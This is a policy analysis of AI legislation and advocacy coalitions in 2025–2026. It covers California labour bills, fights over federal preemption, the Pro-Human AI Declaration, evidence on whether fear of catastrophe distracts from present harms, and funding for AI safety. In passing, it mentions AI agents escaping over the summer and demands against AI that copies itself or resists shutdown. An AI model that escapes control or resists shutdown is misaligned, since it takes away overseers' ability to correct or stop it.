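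The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists several other new laws:

- SB 951 requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI.
- AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.
- AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or to collect data from their brains and nerves.
- AB 1979 keeps licensed health professionals, and not AI, in charge of clinical decisions.

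Newsom vetoed two bills meant to protect health-care workers. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. She called the new laws "a big win" but was unhappy about the vetoes.

These laws do more for the workers they cover than SB 53 does for anyone harmed by AI today. They restrict what employers may do, while SB 53 mostly requires AI companies to explain and follow their own precautions. California now has laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks, but it passed them as separate bills.

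### Whether the safety groups returned the favour

The unions supported SB 53 although it had little to do with most of their members' jobs. It is harder to tell whether safety groups did as much for the workplace bills.

According to the federation, the sponsors of the five workplace and health-care bills that Newsom signed on the last day were all unions, including the Teamsters and the California Nurses Association. No AI safety group sponsored any of them, nor did Encode or Economic Security California Action, the two groups that had sponsored both of Wiener's bills.

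This is suggestive, but it isn't a fair comparison by itself, because the unions didn't sponsor SB 53 either. They registered their support, and the equivalent would be a letter from the Future of Life Institute or the Secure AI Project supporting SB 947. A group can also testify at a hearing or telephone the governor's office without becoming a sponsor. The lists of sponsors can show who led the campaign, but not whether safety groups helped in other ways.

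The unions clearly succeeded because they represent many voters and could offer or withhold help with a presidential campaign. Liz Shuler, the head of the national union federation AFL-CIO, credited "the labor movement and its allies" with overcoming millions of dollars of corporate lobbying, but did not name an AI safety group among those allies. Even enthusiastic support from a safety group would probably have added little to the unions' pressure.

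Safety groups also have some good reasons to stay out of workplace bills. A small organisation that knows about biological weapons may have nothing useful to say about bathroom surveillance, and it may lose the Republican or business support it needs for its own bills. But unions face similar choices, and three labour organisations still endorsed a bill about catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths. A safety group that says it wants to address both concerns could likewise endorse a workplace bill without hiring experts.

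The case for reciprocity is stronger inside SB 53 than outside it. Unions and public-interest groups won six of the 14 seats on CalCompute's planning body, and the employees most likely to discover a catastrophic danger gained some protection. But legislators dropped contractors from those protections, made CalCompute depend on future funding and included nothing on discrimination or working conditions. The partners most concerned with catastrophic risk got a law that addressed it, while the unions had to win their own laws a year later.

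Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, has said that there is still work to do on AI in health care. If the unions bring back the two vetoed health-care bills, the committee analyses will list which of their SB 53 partners have registered support, which would be a simple test of how strong the partnership is.

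## National coalitions in the United States in 2025 and 2026

Congress could preempt, or override, all of California's AI laws, whether they protect warehouse workers or guard against engineered pathogens. From 2025 on, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress repeatedly tried to preempt state AI rules. A single clause could have removed protections for children, job applicants and performers along with rules for frontier developers, so the groups behind those laws had a reason to oppose preemption together even if they agreed on little else.

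### The fight over preemption

In spring 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (The Markup, 2025) lists the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the moratorium's opponents. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected too.

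A compromise nearly split this alliance. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and Ted Cruz, who championed the ban, agreed to shorten it to five years. Their compromise would have let states protect artists' voices and children online if the rules did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That might have satisfied musicians and children's advocates while leaving laws on biased hiring software or frontier models exposed to the ban. But Blackburn backed out a day later, according to The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025), and proposed removing the ban altogether. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

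The senators agreed about AI less than the margin suggests. Some of the Republican rebels were defending the rights of state governments as much as any particular law. Once a handful of them had joined the Democrats, the ban was certain to fail, so senators had little to gain by voting for it.

In late 2025, supporters of preemption tried again by adding it to the annual defence bill. Republican leaders dropped it after protests from parents, unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers, MacKenzie reported in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House and House Republicans considered attaching preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House,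 GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026). Like Blackburn's compromise, that plan offered children's advocates something they wanted in exchange for giving up other people's protections.

In May 2026, despite the coalition's victories in Congress, Colorado replaced its law against algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one based on notices. No court had yet ruled on the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

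### A bill that could divide the allies

By then the coalition was also worried about an ally, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had helped defeat the 2025 ban. She was negotiating a federal AI bill with Jay Obernolte, a leading Republican supporter of preemption. On 21 May, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), 47 organisations urged her to withdraw from the negotiations. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the National Employment Law Project, the American Association of People with Disabilities and many parents' groups.

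The Future of Life Institute also signed, although the letter didn't mention catastrophic risk. The letter's examples were deepfake pornography, addictive social media and chatbots that endanger children. The signature counts against critics' claim that safety groups never support anyone else's causes, but the institute had its own reasons to oppose preemption, since a federal law could also block state rules on frontier models.

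In June, Trahan and Obernolte published their draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable", according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). More than 200 state legislators warned that the draft could override, without replacing, laws against building AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers. Bullock (2026) reached a similar verdict on frontier safety grounds in *Congress Should Do Something*. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall.

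The sponsors then narrowed the clause and introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It would also make them submit to independent audits, which SB 53 doesn't require. In those three areas, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but they would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

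The 2025 ban had threatened state laws on both present harms and catastrophic risk, but the FRONTIER Act mainly limited what states could do about catastrophic risk, so a group that cared only about present harms had less reason to fight it. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft but supported the new bill, as Lori Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. The group also praised the bill on its merits, so the narrower limit on states may not fully explain its support.

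Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that has campaigned against preemption throughout, still objected that states would lose their powers at once, while the private auditors meant to oversee the companies would take years to establish. It also feared that courts might apply loosely drafted wording to laws that protect patients and consumers.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws stronger than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The bill was still in committee, and any bill not passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House.

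The technology industry would gain much less from a floor. The trade group CCIA wants one national rulebook and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about productivity and how fast businesses adopt AI.

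### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Groups can oppose preemption together without agreeing on what AI laws should contain. The Future of Life Institute tried to go further in January 2026, when it gathered unions, churches, conservative broadcasters and progressive campaigners in New Orleans to agree on shared demands. On 4 March, they published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which lists 33 principles in five categories.

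| Group | Examples of demands | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge (7 principles) | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it; off-switches; no AI that copies itself or resists shutdown | Loss of control |
| Avoiding concentration of power (6) | No AI monopolies or bailouts; shared prosperity | Corporate power and work |
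| Protecting the human experience (7) | Testing chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts; labels on AI-generated content; no emotional exploitation of children | Unsafe chatbots and deepfakes |
| Human agency and liberty (6) | Rights to see and delete personal data; no legal personhood for AI | Privacy and civil liberties |
| Responsibility and accountability (7) | Liability for developers and deployers; independent safety standards | Present harms and catastrophic risk |

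The Declaration has roughly as many principles on present harms as on catastrophic risks. One demand explicitly covers both, with criminal penalties for executives responsible for banned systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the Declaration, 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

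But none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, the harm that first brought much of the AI ethics community together. General demands for trustworthy AI and legal liability could cover a biased hiring tool, but only by inference. The drafters may have left discrimination out to keep conservative support, though they haven't said so. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute partly addressed this omission in a supplementary statement that warned of "dangerous, discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asked for limits on AI at work and protection of workers' civil rights.

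By early December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. They included Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report.

Meredith Whittaker was among the first to endorse the coalition's principles, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Her endorsement is surprising because the principles include a demand to prohibit superintelligence, and she once dismissed existential risk as a ghost story. She may have changed her mind, or she may want the limits on corporate power and not care much about the rest. Either would be consistent with signing, because in the version the Future of Life Institute (2026) published from New Orleans, signatories agree only with "the spirit"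 of the principles.

So a signature on the Declaration is good evidence that someone can tolerate the other side's demands and doesn't mind being publicly associated with that side. It doesn't show which demands the signatory would give up first, or whether the teachers' union will ever lobby on superintelligence.

### The mobilisation of September 2026

The coalition had its best chance to attract attention after the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The digital rights group Fight for the Future responded on 14 September, two days after the heads of the big laboratories called for a slowdown. The group is best known for campaigning against AI in surveillance and warfare, which makes it an unlikely ally of people accused of ignoring present harms.

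Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, said that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" but that people should believe them about the danger. In the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she called for regulation that holds companies accountable for "the harm they've already done, while also preventing future harm". This is the "address both" reply from someone with no obvious interest in playing down present harms. Her conditions, that lawmakers should not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies, would rule out some measures that safety researchers favour, such as limits on open weights and licences for a few large firms.

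The Future of Life Institute scheduled a "Pro-Human Assembly" for the next day. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists Coxon, Bannon, Senators Bernie Sanders and Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and several labour leaders among the speakers. Many of them had more immediate concerns than extinction. Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to make safety "as important as innovation" and cited as an example an agreement with Microsoft that protects students' data. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both AI and social media.

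Curi thought it "far from settled" whether such alliances would lead to policy. The coalition had already suffered one electoral defeat. In June, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was also due to speak, had lost a congressional primary in which AI safety was a central issue.

### The letter to Senate leaders

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. They said that the most advanced AI systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), makes three main demands:

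- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent auditors should evaluate advanced models and how companies develop them, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should set a floor and let states go further.

Only in the last full paragraph do the signatories ask Congress to consider further steps as well, such as protecting whistleblowers and making chatbots safer for children. They don't mention discrimination or workplace surveillance.

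A critic could cite the signatories' position as a clear illustration of the rejoinder. They described rules for advanced models as the minimum and rules for children's chatbots as an extra, even though families were already suing over the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots. No union signed, although labour leaders had been scheduled to speak at the Assembly the day before.

Defenders could reply that the signatories were describing the foundation for a law on "frontier AI risks", in response to AI agents escaping over the summer, and that a separate bill can address child safety. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us, which campaign for young people, accepted the order of priorities. The third demand would also protect state laws on present harms as much as those on frontier models.

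The letter to Trahan in May helps to judge between these readings. It put children first and left out catastrophic risks, so the order of priorities evidently depends on the occasion and on who writes the draft. But most groups signed only the text closer to their own cause. Of the 47 organisations that signed in May, only seven also signed in September, counting Demand Progress and its sister organisation as one. Encode, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute were among the seven. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project, FAR.AI and the Alliance for Secure AI signed in September but not in May. Some groups may not have been invited, and the September organisers were in a hurry. Even so, the two lists look more like neighbouring coalitions with a few shared members than like one movement.

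### A ban on superintelligence and a warning to candidates

On 23 September, Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a department could in principle enforce rules on biased software as well as dangerous models. The ban is stricter than the Declaration's, which would end once scientists and the public were satisfied, so its signatories need not support the bill. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then.

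Sanders has tried to serve both concerns before. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that his reasons included the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being and "our very survival". The article predicts that he will struggle to build a broad coalition of AI sceptics.

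On 7 October, a month before the midterm elections, Guardrails Action warned candidates in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Democrats won the House, but voters had many other reasons to choose them. The new members' votes on preemption will be a better measure of whether the warning worked.

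### Whether the coalition spreads the industry's story

On 17 September, Bender and colleagues objected to such alliances altogether, complaining of "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" that talk about an AI apocalypse. They also criticized policymakers "who should know better" for falling for what they consider Big Tech's own narrative. They argue that people who fear AI and people who promote it both believe that its development is inevitable and that it will become autonomous and powerful. On this view, campaigning for a ban on superintelligence still promotes the idea that the companies can build it.

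The Future of Life Institute had explained its reasons in March, well before this attack. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, began with present harms, saying that companies had "harmed children and ruined lives at a disturbing scale". He then warned that they were about to eliminate jobs and concentrate power in a few billionaires' hands. Max Tegmark, a co-founder, said in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* that a few powerful companies are open about wanting to build superintelligence, which by definition could do every human job.

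This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the coalition ignores present harms, but it doesn't answer Bender, because Tegmark takes the companies' ambitions seriously and she thinks they are hype. The Declaration is closer to her position than Tegmark is. One of its principles would require companies to describe their systems' abilities and limits honestly, which is close to what she has long wanted. In its supplement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute also refuses to "concede to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable", so members can evidently reject the story that Bender says the coalition spreads.

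Her objection is more persuasive as a warning about who leads. The Future of Life Institute organised both the New Orleans meeting and the Assembly, and planned to spend up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign. Partners who depend on its invitations may find it hard to change the order of priorities.

In the spring, the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups sent Congress a letter with 40 signatories asking it to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation. The Future of Life Institute added its name afterwards, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Such support for labour was hard to find in California, although signing a letter that has already been sent takes very little effort.

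Safety groups would find it harder to refuse a deal if the new Congress offered strict rules for frontier models in exchange for weaker state laws on discrimination. Garcia has already rejected a similar trade. "We don't trade lives," she told Curi, explaining that parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act.

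## Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms

The distraction argument holds that people who are busy worrying about catastrophe stop thinking about present harms. This loss is less deliberate than a political trade, such as a legislator giving up state laws on discrimination to get strict rules for frontier models. Researchers have tested the argument fairly well on members of the public, but hardly at all on the legislators, editors and funders whose attention matters most.

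### The headline experiments

The best evidence comes from three online experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose one that fits the data after seeing the results.

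In each study, one group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

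Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the answers. The last column gives the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses.

| What participants judged | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
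|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
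| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The only result suggesting distraction came from Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The drop disappeared in Study 3, which was larger and in which participants answered questions about every outcome instead of one chosen at random. Its figures imply that any real drop was probably smaller than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

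Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, a fair reading that is more cautious than their title. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes likewise says only that debate about distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says that the catastrophe headlines clearly increased concern about present harms, but after the adjustment only Study 1 supports that.

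The experiments can't show what happens to someone who reads such headlines every day for a month, as many people did in September 2026. The ratings also didn't require participants to choose between concerns. They could give both bias and extinction a nine out of ten, but a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings, which force a choice, in the first two studies, but they base their conclusion on the separate ratings.

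*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence that concern about catastrophe does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

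An earlier and much smaller survey had similar results. A participant in a course on AI safety asked 82 students about AI safety and AI bias, and varied which came first. Students who answered the safety questions first were no less concerned about bias, and were more supportive of policies against it. Asking about bias first had no such effect on support for safety. The increase in support may well be due to chance. The survey measured three attitudes in each direction, and six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

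### The evidence from 2023

When the dispute became public in 2023, both sides mostly asserted that talk of extinction did or didn't distract from present harms. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, complained that nobody had checked, and late that year he reviewed five kinds of evidence.

Grunewald looked first at policy. Biden's executive order covered bias, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The Bletchley summit, however, suggested that concern about catastrophe was crowding out concern about present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to existential risk. He gave the summit less weight because international meetings suit problems that are global by nature.

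Grunewald then looked at Google searches and found that interest in prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose after that spring's extinction warnings. He also built a simple statistical model of how searches about existential risk affected other searches. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies) in existential risk searches went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were close to zero. He assumed that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search, which he admitted was unrealistic.

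Critics of doom talk, including Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan, had also gained Twitter followers faster than before, some of them perhaps because they were answering it. Two large foundations were still making grants to AI ethics groups, though Grunewald noted that a change of mood can take many months to affect grants.

Last, he drew a comparison with environmentalism, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or habitat loss. He didn't find the comparison very persuasive, because few environmentalists doubt the long-term dangers of climate change, while many AI ethics researchers doubt that AI could cause extinction.

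Grunewald called each strand of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction argument. A British poll from the week of the Bletchley summit fits his conclusion. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18 percent of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI was mentioned, while 50 percent thought first of everyday effects such as jobs. These figures had barely changed since an earlier poll, despite front-page stories about an AI apocalypse.

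Grunewald later added that he no longer considered the question important. He wrote that people would do better to argue about how large each risk is, because agreement on that would end the dispute over distraction. This is partly right, since few people would mind being distracted from a minor problem by a real threat of extinction. But the two communities also differ in values, so they could agree on the odds and still disagree about priorities. Both would also still want to know whether a campaign about one danger will reduce support for their work on the other.

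### Public concern up to September 2026

If fear of catastrophe displaced other worries, concern about present harms should have fallen as that fear grew. Polls by YouGov (2025), Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*) have repeated their questions often enough to check this.

| Share of Americans | Earlier | Later | Pollster |
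|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) | YouGov |
| Very concerned about misleading deepfakes | 58% (March 2025) | 63% (June 2025) | YouGov |
| Expecting AI to reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
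| Workers worried that technology will make their job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) | Saad |

Fears about extinction, deepfakes and jobs all rose over roughly the same period. The changes in the first two rows are small enough that chance could explain most of them, because each poll has a margin of error of 4 points, which makes the margin for the difference between two polls nearly 6 points. Chance is less likely to explain the change in the job figures. In the YouGov data, however, the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025. Later polls show job fears increasing again.

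Most of these polls predate the warnings of September 2026. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little since March, so three weeks of alarming news had evidently not eased concern about AI's everyday effects. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found worries about jobs alongside support for slowing AI development.

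According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry has risen from 42 to 61 percent since 2023, while the share of conservatives has stayed almost the same, at 44 percent. Liberals are also the most likely to support laws against algorithmic discrimination, so crowding-out among them would especially hurt the AI ethics community. Pollsters could usefully ask whether the liberals who now fear extinction care less about discrimination than they did before.

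Worry is also a poor guide to what people want politicians to do first. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. If fear of extinction doesn't make voters give AI a higher priority, it probably doesn't displace many of their other concerns.

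People who campaign about catastrophe also have practical reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, harms closer to daily life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern.

### News coverage and legislators' time

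Crowding-out is more plausible in newspapers than in readers' opinions because newspapers have limited space. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) measured the share of articles in each country that covered each kind of AI risk. The shares differed significantly between countries for every category except privacy and security. These figures are a useful baseline, but comparing countries can't show whether stories about extinction replace stories about discrimination.

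The answer could also depend on whether one measures the number of articles on present harms or their share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in August, 20 of them on present harms, and 300 in September, 30 of them on present harms. The number has risen by half but the share has halved, so people could accurately cite the newspaper as evidence for or against crowding out.

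Members of Congress have raised the two kinds of concern together. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House subcommittee's roundtable that April. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked whether to outlaw AI-made pornographic images of real people, and the conversation then turned to existential fears. But the two kinds of concern could still compete when the House legislates, because it can vote on only so many bills.

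Few members of Congress seem to have been preoccupied with advanced AI before September. *What Washington Says About AGI* counted roughly 20 who took artificial general intelligence seriously, or about 4 percent, and some of those didn't discuss extinction. The count is approximate because an AI model extracted and analysed the members' statements. Even so, fear of catastrophe is unlikely to have taken much of Congress's time by then, unless those few members had unusual control over the agenda.

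This may have changed in September. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, and urged them to act. Representative Greg Casar called the situation "an emergency" and demanded hearings and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. By the end of the month, though, Newsom had signed most of the unions' state AI bills. Those bills were already far along, so their signing is weak evidence of what legislators will take up next.

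Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He now thought talk of extinction had distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy. He said the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, "despite their general unwillingness to work together". His change of mind carries some weight because he doubts many of the safety community's predictions. But Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and Narayanan spoke before the International AI Safety Report dropped its section on bias.

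*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* suggests that concern about present harms may instead have weakened concern about catastrophe. On this account, the Trump administration came to associate the word "safety" with bias and ethics, and officials who might have listened to warnings about extinction stopped listening. That fits the removal of "safety" from the names of American institutions, though the administration had other reasons to dislike regulation.

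### What a convincing test would compare

To detect crowding-out among policymakers, researchers would have to estimate what they would have done without the warnings. Suppose a committee held four hearings on present harms in the year before a wave of catastrophe warnings and four in the year after. Nothing seems to have changed. But suppose a similar committee that ignored the warnings went from four hearings to six, because chatbots were harming more people. The effect of the warnings would then be

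(4 − 4) − (6 − 4) = −2 hearings.

The first committee held two fewer hearings than it probably would have otherwise. The same problem affects the polls and Grunewald's evidence, because concern about present harms might have risen even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers would also need to know which hearings the committee dropped to make time for catastrophe, since dropping hearings on drug prices would not reduce the time spent on AI's present harms.

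Committees that missed the news are hard to find, but researchers could create a comparison by experiment. They could offer a briefing on catastrophic risk to a randomly chosen half of a large group of state legislators, and a briefing on an unrelated subject, such as quantum computing, to the rest. They would count the bills, hearings and staff hours that each half devoted to present harms over the following year. Less work on present harms in the first half than in the second would support the distraction argument, while more would support "address both". Researchers could also offer a third group a briefing on present harms, to test whether that reduces interest in catastrophe.

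September 2026 offers a cheaper test, but a messier one, because the Hugging Face break-in was both a present harm and a warning of something worse, and the midterm campaign soon took up legislators' time. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how politicians discuss AI and work, assembled about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments. Researchers could use similar records to count weekly mentions of extinction, discrimination and surveillance, then compare legislators who took up the September warnings with colleagues who didn't. They would also have to check which bills reached a vote, since legislators can talk about a problem without acting on it.

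Surveys that re-interview the same people would also help. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, but all the officials lived through the same news, so it is hard to separate the effect of extinction warnings from that of ChatGPT. For the general public, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July, 1,241 of whom it had also interviewed that winter. Another round could show whether the people whose fear of catastrophe grew most after September became less concerned about present harms. Funders are easier to study than either group because many publish the date, recipient and amount of each grant.

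## Where the money goes

The rejoinder rests largely on the claim that donors and governments spend far more on catastrophic risk than on present harms. Among private foundations, the critics seem to be right. In 2025, the best-known funder of AI safety gave nearly five times as much to that field as a coalition of ten foundations plans to spend each year on AI's effects on ordinary people. But the comparison depends heavily on what one counts, and including a single commitment by OpenAI would reverse it.

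### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main grant-maker of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set it up. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that Coefficient made about $840 million in grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million, or 58 percent, went to "long-term and existential risk". Most of this paid for AI safety, but such causes also include preparing for pandemics, so spending on AI was probably somewhat below $490 million.

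In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, promised $500 million over five years to the Humanity AI initiative. It is the nearest equivalent for present harms, though not a close one. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers $10 million for projects on education, work and the economy, or the arts, led by the people AI affects. A union fighting automated dismissals could apply, but a group that investigates biased policing software would struggle to fit its work into those subjects.

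The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is richer than either. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes the $1 billion as an early part of a $25 billion commitment. The foundation divides its work into curing diseases, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes.

Anthropic's donors could eventually give far more. The company went public in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of charitable money whose value depends on the share price. Anthropic put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees pledge shares to charity through a scheme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one pledged. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, but Anthropic described these promises in its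 stock market filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Governments spend much less. Britain's AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024. Public research funders also support work closer to present harms. In 2023, Britain's national research funder, UKRI, announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a university-based programme. The US National Science Foundation and Amazon had earlier agreed to spend up to a combined $20 million on research into fairness.

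| Funder | Year | Amount | Status | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | Nearly $490 million | Granted | Long-term and existential risk |
| Humanity AI | 2025 to 2030 | $500 million | Pledged | Giving communities power over how AI is built, governed and used |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | At least $1 billion | Pledged | Disease, jobs, AI resilience and communities |
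| OpenAI | 2026 | $1 billion | Committed | Cyberdefence for essential services |
| Anthropic | 2026 | $200 million | Committed | Studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 2026 | About $74 billion in shares | Set aside | Still open |
| Anthropic's employees, with company match | 2026 | About $70 billion in shares | Pledged | Varies by employee |
| Anthropic's founders | 2026 | $112 billion in shares | Revocable pledge | Undecided |
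| UK AI Security Institute | Yearly | £66 million | Public budget | Security risks from advanced AI |
| US AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Up to $10 million | Public budget | Testing and standards |
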